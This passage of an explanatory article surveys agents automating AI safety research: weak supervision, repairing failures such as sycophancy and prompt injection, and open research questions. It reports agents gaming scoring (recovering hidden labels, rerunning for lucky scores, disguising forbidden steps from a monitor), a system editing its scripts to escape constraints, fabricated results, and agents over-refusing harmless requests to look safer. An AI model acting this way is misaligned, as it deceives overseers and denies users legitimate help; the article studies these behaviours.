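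These scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks, and so could not have fitted them to quirks in the data. A plausible cause of the failure on code is that the second method relies heavily on the untrained student's own judgments, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

Finally, the team tried a method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset about which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was too small a change to distinguish from noise.

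According to the detailed account by Wen and colleagues, this trial used the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the winning method, which scored 0.97, would work on a production model. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed the trial, and Anthropic's summary also says the trial used the agents' most effective method.

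Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. If the student in the earlier example gives reply A a 51% chance instead of 70%, and the teacher still chooses B with 60% reliability, the weights become 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204 for A and 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.294 for B. B then has a probability of about 59%, so the label stays B. With preferences this weak, the student trains on much the same labels the teacher gave it.

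The researchers suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew. They had only asked it to answer A or B in a single token. It might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned before choosing, but they didn't test this. The null result could therefore be due more to poor prompting than to a flaw in the method.

How well a method works may depend on the size of the model. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in the main experiment because the small models weren't capable enough, but they might work on larger ones. A method that relies on a large model's good first guesses may also be useless on a small one. Agents that search on small models for speed may therefore discard the methods a company would most want for its largest model. A production method also has to run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems, and PGR doesn't measure either.

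These transfer tests are especially important because weak supervision is meant for tasks without known answers. The agents could improve their methods because a scoring service graded them against the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such service, and if they did, they could train the model on the correct answers instead of using weak supervision. They would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on tasks without them. Anthropic hopes to do something like this well before superhuman models arrive, by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to evaluate vaguer work, such as whether a research project is well scoped. If a method failed there, as the second one did on code, the failure might go unnoticed, because nobody would have the correct labels needed to calculate its PGR.

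## Can agents repair known alignment failures?

When an audit finds that a model flatters its users, someone has to train the flattery out. That usually means writing examples of the bad behaviour and the desired one, training the model on them, checking that it hasn't picked up a new fault, and repeating the process. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used agents to carry out this process.

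A3 starts from one example of the unwanted behaviour. One agent guesses what in the prompt caused the failure, then proposes variations, each at most two changes away from an earlier guess. For every variation, it generates 20 prompts that should trigger the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones. Before proposing more variations, it receives data on how often the target model failed on the earlier prompts and overreacted to the harmless ones. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 variations.

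The harmless prompts guard against the contrarian model described earlier, which disagrees with everyone. In the sycophancy data, the user sometimes disputes a correct answer and the model should keep that answer, but in the harmless prompts the user disputes a wrong answer and the model should concede.

A second agent trains the target on both kinds of prompt, mixed with ordinary chatbot data to help the target keep its other skills. The agent chooses the proportions and training settings, looks at the results, and tries again, for 30 rounds in the main experiments. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most one percentage point on capability tests, and as few overreactions as possible.

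In tests for sycophancy, the repaired Qwen 2.5 7B model failed on 5.3% of prompts from variations kept out of training, and wrongly resisted the user on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On a benchmark from other researchers, its sycophancy rate fell from 68% to 42%. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but the same agent wrote both the training and test prompts for A3, which probably made A3's test easier. On an outside benchmark for political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two capability tests barely changed.

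Adapting to earlier results seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a fixed procedure on jailbreaks that nest several simple tricks in one prompt. The fixed procedure generated ten times as many prompts as it needed and kept the 10% that provoked the worst answers. After training, the model still failed on 12.7% of the held-out prompts.

A3 was much less effective on Llama 3.1 8B, which easily lost other skills during training. Settings that had worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, but the rate of sycophancy then fell by only just over two percentage points.

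### Five agents for each failure

A3's agents chose the data and settings, but the main training method was fixed. Chen and colleagues let agents invent the method as well, and tested this on ten failures. Anthropic's alignment blog published the project in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

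For each failure, the team chose a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Four librarian agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with a recipe for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and scores on a forum. In each round, an agent picked a method and wrote a short paper about it. The system froze the paper before any training began, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to suit the result.

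A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from the agent itself or from a larger model. Without the rule about larger models, Claude could have written thousands of honest answers for the small model to imitate. That might have worked well, but a company repairing its most capable model has no better model to imitate. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described.

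Each approved method was tested in a short training run on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agents submitted a whole model, got back only summary scores, and never saw a test question. In the weak-supervision project, agents had instead submitted answers to a scoring service, which let some of them recover hidden test labels.

Some agents still tried to cheat. Another monitor read the transcripts afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. Agents had rerun an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, made their training data imitate a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

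### How the score works

The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. On each one, the evaluator measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gaps, the product is 0.08 and the score is 0.43. If it closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0 of the gaps, the ordinary average is also 0.43, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by mastering two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

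Chen and colleagues report these scores for the best method on each failure:

| Failure | What the tests penalize | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
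| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source text doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
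| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers to questions it can't answer | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.97 from the weak-supervision project because their ceiling is a perfect score, rather than what the student model achieved with correct labels. A model with two billion parameters may be unable to reach a perfect score by any method.

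Progress on sycophancy was uneven across the three benchmarks. The best method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on another. Its low overall score of 26% is the geometric mean of all three results, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

### What the agents came up with

Most of the methods were variations on published work. According to Anthropic, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary training on example answers to preference optimization when it scored better.

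The winning method for deception shows what they added. Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for an answer they like, or asks it to continue a text that already contains the mistake. The agent's paper notes that the obvious repair, training the model to ignore the added text, could also teach it to ignore legitimate additions, such as a request for a particular format. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that were identical except that the planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

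The best human proposal for the same failure also trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using the model's own answers as targets. It also included cases where the pressure favoured the correct answer. The main difference was that it concentrated on prompts where the model had given in.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with fewer options. When the agents could train only on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could build any data the rules allowed. When they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. The unrestricted search reached 26.4%. The best method there first shifted the frozen copy's internal activity away from sycophancy, which made the copy a better teacher.

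Each restricted search ran only once, so the small differences mean little. But the jump from 4.5% to 18.7% suggests that the choice of training method mattered more here than the choice of data. A3's agents could not choose their main training method, which was always training on example answers.

### Do the repairs work on other tests?

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some of these hidden tests were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new setting where it had to use tools. The power-seeking test used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already been improving scores on.

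For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size. The improvement on that benchmark held up. This is a better result than the weak-supervision project got when it moved a method to a production model, but the largest model here had only 14 billion parameters.

They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, so this test was the least likely to overstate how well they worked. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

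The size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), which is about 86% of the distance to a perfect score. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or about 28% of the distance, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The audit is harsher because it scores the worst moment in a conversation, but the benchmark result alone would still have made the repair look much more successful than it was.

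*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also reports that, for two failures, the method ranked highest on the benchmarks did little or no better in the audit than one from the middle of the rankings. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure. They suggest several possible explanations, including that there was nothing more to learn from the benchmarks or that the small models were near their limit.

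Another experiment favours the first explanation. The researchers had a judge reject any proposal it didn't find surprising enough, to push the agents away from standard methods. On sycophancy, the resulting method beat the usual one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the new method only matched the usual one on the benchmarks but was much safer in the audit. In both cases, the benchmark scores didn't show which method would do better in the audit.

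The repairs would probably have been worse if the agents had worked with fewer benchmarks. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved their scores on it, but had almost no effect on average on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

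More searching on a single benchmark would not have fixed this, because the agents were already good at raising whatever score they were given. They lacked a set of tests varied enough that only a real change in behaviour could raise every score. Human researchers supplied these tests, and for each benchmark they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure.

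### What the repairs cost

A model that refuses every request would do very well on a jailbreak test, so the evaluator also ran three capability tests, on general knowledge, school mathematics, and following precise instructions such as a word limit. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

That rule lets through large losses. Suppose the untrained model follows the instructions in 80% of the 200 test prompts, and the repaired model does so in 69%. Their intervals, about 74.5% to 85.5% and about 62.6% to 75.4%, overlap slightly, so the method passes, even though the drop is significant under a standard test for the difference between two percentages. Chen and colleagues say a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail, so the check could rule out a collapse but couldn't show that nothing had changed.

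Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. None of these drops is large enough to fail the check. But if training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The true probability is higher because some of the results share a model and so aren't fully independent, but a real loss is still the best explanation.

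The other abilities declined less. General knowledge scores stayed the same or rose for eight of the ten methods. Math scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking and by 5 for social bias.

It makes sense that instruction-following suffered most. A model learning to resist prompt injection has to disregard some of the instructions it reads, and with little training it may learn to disregard others too. The deception agent built its data to avoid this problem, yet its model was among the five with the largest drops.

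The revised paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualifier the first version lacked. Anthropic's summary still says the fixes don't degrade capabilities, which is stronger than the evidence allows. None of the three tests would show damage to abilities such as programming or holding a long conversation.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI tools to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal before the team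 implemented it and trained the model three times.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best of seven human ideas. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9) to overtake the best human idea. Five agents worked in parallel, so this is about 32 hours of agent work.

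But the researchers could not iterate, because they wrote their proposals without running experiments and never learned the results. The scoring penalized first drafts especially heavily, since a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved or failed the capability check. All nine human ideas for social bias and reward hacking scored zero. An agent whose method scored zero could see which benchmark caused this, change a setting and try again.

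The agents needed almost ten hours to pass the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. If their early ideas had been much better than the researchers', they would have taken the lead at once, so their advantage on those failures seems to have come from being able to test and revise.

For most failures, the agents' figures are also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so they are probably somewhat too high. Noise could hardly turn 10% into 67%, but it might account for some of the closer results. Anthropic highlights that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers closed 20%, but this compares the agents' winning scores from several runs with all the human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at 20%.

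Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and say that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, with more time and stronger incentives. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A fairer comparison would let the human researchers run experiments for a few days, or limit each agent to one untested proposal.

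### Starting the agents from a human idea

Agents given an expert's idea to build on scored about the same as agents that chose their own direction. The researchers began each of 30 new runs with one of the human proposals. The agents had to implement the proposal faithfully before trying to improve it, and they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own approach.

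This seems to conflict with the weak-supervision project, in which Wen and colleagues got better results by assigning directions. But each of their nine agents had a different direction, whereas in these 30 runs a whole team shared one idea, which can't make its agents try different things. The jailbreak teams described earlier did no better either, even though each agent had a different proposal.

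The literature survey may also matter, because an expert's proposal may have added little to what the agents could already read there. In a sycophancy test without internet access, the score was 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. The weak-supervision agents had no such survey, so even a rough hint may have helped them more.

The earlier benefit may also have been partly due to chance, since Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind. Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same sycophancy search could change the result more than removing the survey did.

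The later experiment is larger, but it shows only that agents didn't need an expert to tell them which method to try first. People had already chosen the failure and the benchmarks, and the agents could read about published methods.

### Repairing everything at once

Training away one failure can make another worse, and a search that scores only sycophancy wouldn't detect that. In two runs of a week each, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* had twelve agents reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at the same time, in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This time the scores came from Petri.

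The agents reduced all ten alignment failures in both models, and fixing one rarely made another much worse. The main conflict was between fixing the failures and keeping the models helpful. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Like most of the rejected methods (69 of 73), it made the model refuse harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. Refusing more was the easiest way to make a model look safer, and the agents repeatedly arrived at it. Even the best accepted method only narrowly passed the check on refusals.

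In the most ambitious trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. They chose Sonnet 5, which ranks slightly below Opus 4.8 on an index of general capability, because a company might one day want its current model to align a more capable successor. The checkpoint had already had some training on alignment-related data, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method.

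In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

This is a striking result for so little data, and it shows that the approach can work on a model far larger than those in the main experiments. But the two percentages don't mean the models are almost equally well aligned. The agent used the audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65% is closer to a hill-climbing score than a held-out result. The audit also covered only the ten failures. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to shape the model's behavior in many situations the audit didn't cover.

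The researchers also didn't check whether the repair lasts. Companies often follow alignment training with long periods of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which could undo a change made with 2,400 examples. The researchers expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of autonomous work, since testing each attempted repair would be slow and expensive. And when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

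## Can agents answer an open research question?

An open research question has no fixed scoring method, because someone first has to decide what evidence would count as an answer. Developers have been building systems for this kind of research since 2024. The best known is the AI Scientist, built by researchers at the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia.

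### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist is a system that produces machine-learning papers from start to finish. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a language model generates ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments, plots the results and compiles a manuscript with a literature review. The system then reviews its own paper using a machine-learning conference's guidelines. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a cost of about $15 per paper.

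In the first version, people supplied template code, which the system modified to test its ideas. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the system also used its automated reviewer's scores to choose what to pursue, with no outside review. If that reviewer overrated some kind of bad paper, the system would have tended to produce more papers of that kind.

The second version works without human templates. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the first version often ran short-sighted experiments, so the developers added a tree search. The system writes several versions of the code for an experiment, keeps the ones that perform best, and branches from those to test further hypotheses. If a branch fails, the search can continue from earlier code. This helps when the problem is in the code, but the system still needs a way to tell which branch is better.

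The first version also modified its own execution scripts to escape constraints its developers had set, according to *AI Finds A Way*. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, on which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. It also cites a study in which language models' ideas looked novel on paper but lost most of that novelty once someone carried them out.

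### What one acceptance shows

The developers of the second version submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one paper above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). The reviewers' decisions are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also aren't expected to check every line, so acceptance doesn't establish that the results are correct.

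The low cost of generating papers makes the problem worse. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, and generating all 20 would cost about $300 at the AI Scientist's price. Sakana's team disclosed all three of its submissions, but another developer could report only the accepted papers.

Zochi, a similar system from the company Intology, has worked on a safety question. It produced a paper on Tempest, a method that searches through many possible conversations to jailbreak a model. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for its main proceedings. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. The topic also suits automation unusually well, because the system can measure its progress by whether an attack gets a harmful answer.

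### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a question whose answer no agent could look up, and judges who knew it well. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. An agent worked on each paper's main question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

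The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for the language model, a separate GPU budget, and access to the web. An agent could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

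One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about personas, a language model's stable patterns of behaviour. Personas matter for safety because they can affect how readily a model hacks rewards or takes unapproved actions.

To give a model a trait such as formality, researchers can train it on formal text. Subtracting the original parameters from the trained ones gives the change in each parameter. If traits behave like directions in a space, adding half of every change should make the model somewhat more formal, and adding the changes for two traits should produce both. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break personas down into such directions, measure and control them. It also had to test whether the traits affected some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

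The other question, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off for harmful changes in the data but not for harmless ones, without seeing the correct answers for the new data. The method had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

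Both agents' papers were clear rejections:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### What the agents could do

The agents handled the engineering well. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. Both agents ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU hours. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

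Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But little of that reading appeared in the final papers. The personas agent cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human paper.

The personas agent chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained several open models on each. Training runs on the same trait changed the parameters in more similar directions than runs on different traits did. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. When the agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear, which its reviewer, David Africa of the AI Security Institute, considered significant.

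Africa objected mainly to the choices behind the experiments. The five traits looked hand-picked, and the results didn't hold for a larger set of ten. The agent measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list it had associated with that trait. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so this measure could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was. There were few training texts, and the agent gave little reason for their size or coverage.

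### Five recurring failures

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. The researchers had told the agents to explore before writing, because agents in earlier trials had committed themselves too soon. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after the first method gave some basic positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

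The agent had hoped to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. This was its most ambitious claim, but it abandoned it just as quickly after an early test found no effect. Africa suspects that the small, homemade datasets were largely responsible for the failure to produce reward hacking and broader misalignment, which are hard to elicit even with good data. A researcher who knew this would probably have improved the data before dropping the idea.

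The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. An early AI review gave the personas paper 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer demanded. One experiment compared its method with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. With the same training budget, the agent's method had no advantage, which overturned the paper's main claim. The agent reported this honestly, but then mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ..."

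Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, and spent the remaining time on a paper about that negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work. But he said that inferring a general impossibility from a few failed signals was a "proof by example" fallacy.

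The agents also judged their time and resources poorly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both left more than half of their language-model budgets unspent.

The last was what the researchers call instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule and later ignores it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one free use of the best outside reviewing tool, and one never used it.

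### Was poor judgment the cause?

Settling on an idea too early, answering criticism with caveats and never starting over fit the earlier definition of poor research judgment. Exceeding a page limit is a reliability problem, and misreading the clock falls somewhere between the two. Some of the study's coauthors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on an early belief and couldn't use evidence against it.

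The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that Africa later raised, so a shortage of verification doesn't explain the personas result well. The agent's own final review included the objections that the traits were hand-picked and that a fixed list of words might not measure verbosity. But it listed these serious problems alongside many small ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. It is less clear how good the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

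The scaffold is a more plausible alternative explanation. A bug in OpenClaw made the personas agent lose its working context 5 times and the TabPFN agent 14 times, but the two runs had similar problems. To test the scaffold further, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It improved on the first run by finding real data that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all its money in just over two days.

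The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw caused the problems, but a better scaffold might still help. The researchers had spent less effort adapting Codex, and they didn't repeat the personas experiment. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw after the trial runs, but it made broad changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote in his review that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, which suggests that he compared the two. He has argued elsewhere that judgment is the main bottleneck in alignment research, so his review isn't independent support for that view. But readers can check most of his objections themselves, including that the paper's main text had no graphs of its results and that the word lists could reward the training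 directly.

A different reviewer might have given the personas paper a 3, but the explanation of why it failed depends more on interpretation than the score does. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and seven of the twelve collaborators surveyed before the runs had predicted that a lack of creativity and judgment would be the main cause of any failure. The researchers disclosed this and released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they call their findings tentative.

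The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote up a negative result, but not why it stopped looking for a positive one on the first day.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. Both came from papers aimed at a top conference, and agents might do much better on a modest extension of earlier work. Still, the same pattern appears in the logs of both projects and with two language models. Poor judgment is the best explanation for these failures, though it is unclear from this evidence whether a better model or scaffold would fix it. Trial runs without extended reasoning had produced even worse papers, which suggests that extended reasoning improves judgment at least somewhat.

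### Newer models and other fields

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. The closest existing comparison, by Lee and colleagues, covers science rather than safety. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 15.

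None of the 135 papers met every condition. This overstates how poor the papers were, because a single failed item disqualified a paper, and 128 failed at least partly because of inadequate files or records. When a paper only had to meet 90% of the scientist's criteria for success, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of the 15 problems, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 3 each, and Opus 4.8, the model in the personas experiment, passed on none. The newer models seem better at this work, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers.

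The scientists had already chosen the questions, so the agents' failures can't be due to choosing poor ones. About half of the problems still required an agent to work out which experiment would answer the question. When Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts, they found 34 in which the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target and performed worse on all three new materials, then wrote the paper.

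This looks a lot like the personas agent's habit of adding caveats, but it is weaker evidence about the newest models. The researchers say the 64 attempts cover all nine agents, but they also describe them as a sample from 105 papers, the number seven agents would have produced.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, are much more optimistic. They gave large groups of agents a field or topic, access to the literature, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced many notes, drafts and proofs in optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and concluded that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical work in fields like these. They also warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model at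 that date.

Their result contradicts the personas study less than it might seem to, because their agents could pursue any result within a field, whereas the personas agent had to answer one particular question. Theorists can also check some results by proof. The two researchers had reviewed only part of the output, so they don't yet know how much of it is correct or new.

### Can many attempts replace taste?

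Researchers often call the ability to pick promising ideas "research taste". Wen and colleagues, whose agents did well on weak supervision, doubt that automated research needs it. They argue that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out to work, a sufficiently diverse set of attempts might do equally well. They give the example of estimating the probability that each training label is correct. A researcher with refined taste might choose this method because it sounds elegant, but it may do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs.

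Their argument is strongest when attempts take few resources and can be scored reliably. If one idea in 20 were good, to use invented numbers, 60 independent attempts would include about three good ones. If the scores identify those, nobody needs to know in advance which ideas are promising.

Without such a score, someone still has to find the good results, as with the auditing agents' pooled reports. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts 80% of good papers but also 20% of bad ones. Of the 60 papers, it would accept two or three good ones and about 11 bad ones, so only about one in six accepted papers would be good. The team would still need a lot of taste to pick out the good papers, even if it hadn't needed any to choose ideas.

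In mathematics, where proofs can be checked reliably, agents can make progress by trying many ideas. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 project in which an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about where certain points of a function lie. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It proved that more than 66% of these points lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from a previous best of about 42%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians reviewed the argument, and a computer program checked every step.

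That result answered part of an open question, so the personas agent didn't fail just because its question was open. In the mathematical project, a failed idea could be discarded with little doubt, and a successful proof would convince experts however it was found. On the personas question, a null result could mean that the idea was wrong or that the data were poor, and the agent had to judge which.

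As with auditing, more attempts won't help if they all miss the same idea. The post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests this on four recent alignment papers. Seven language models received each paper's main finding and tried to predict its other experiments, which were hidden. Each model made four lists of up to 64 proposals, and another model judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment.

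For one paper, the models together proposed all eight hidden experiments, although the best single model averaged only 6.5. For another, all seven models combined found only two of seven, and raising the number of proposals per list from 16 to 64 did not uncover any more. The five missing experiments concerned inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on bad behaviour together with an instruction that calls for it, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. None of the models made the connection to inoculation prompting. Even when the authors revealed one of these experiments, three of the models failed to find two of the other experiments in 35 attempts.

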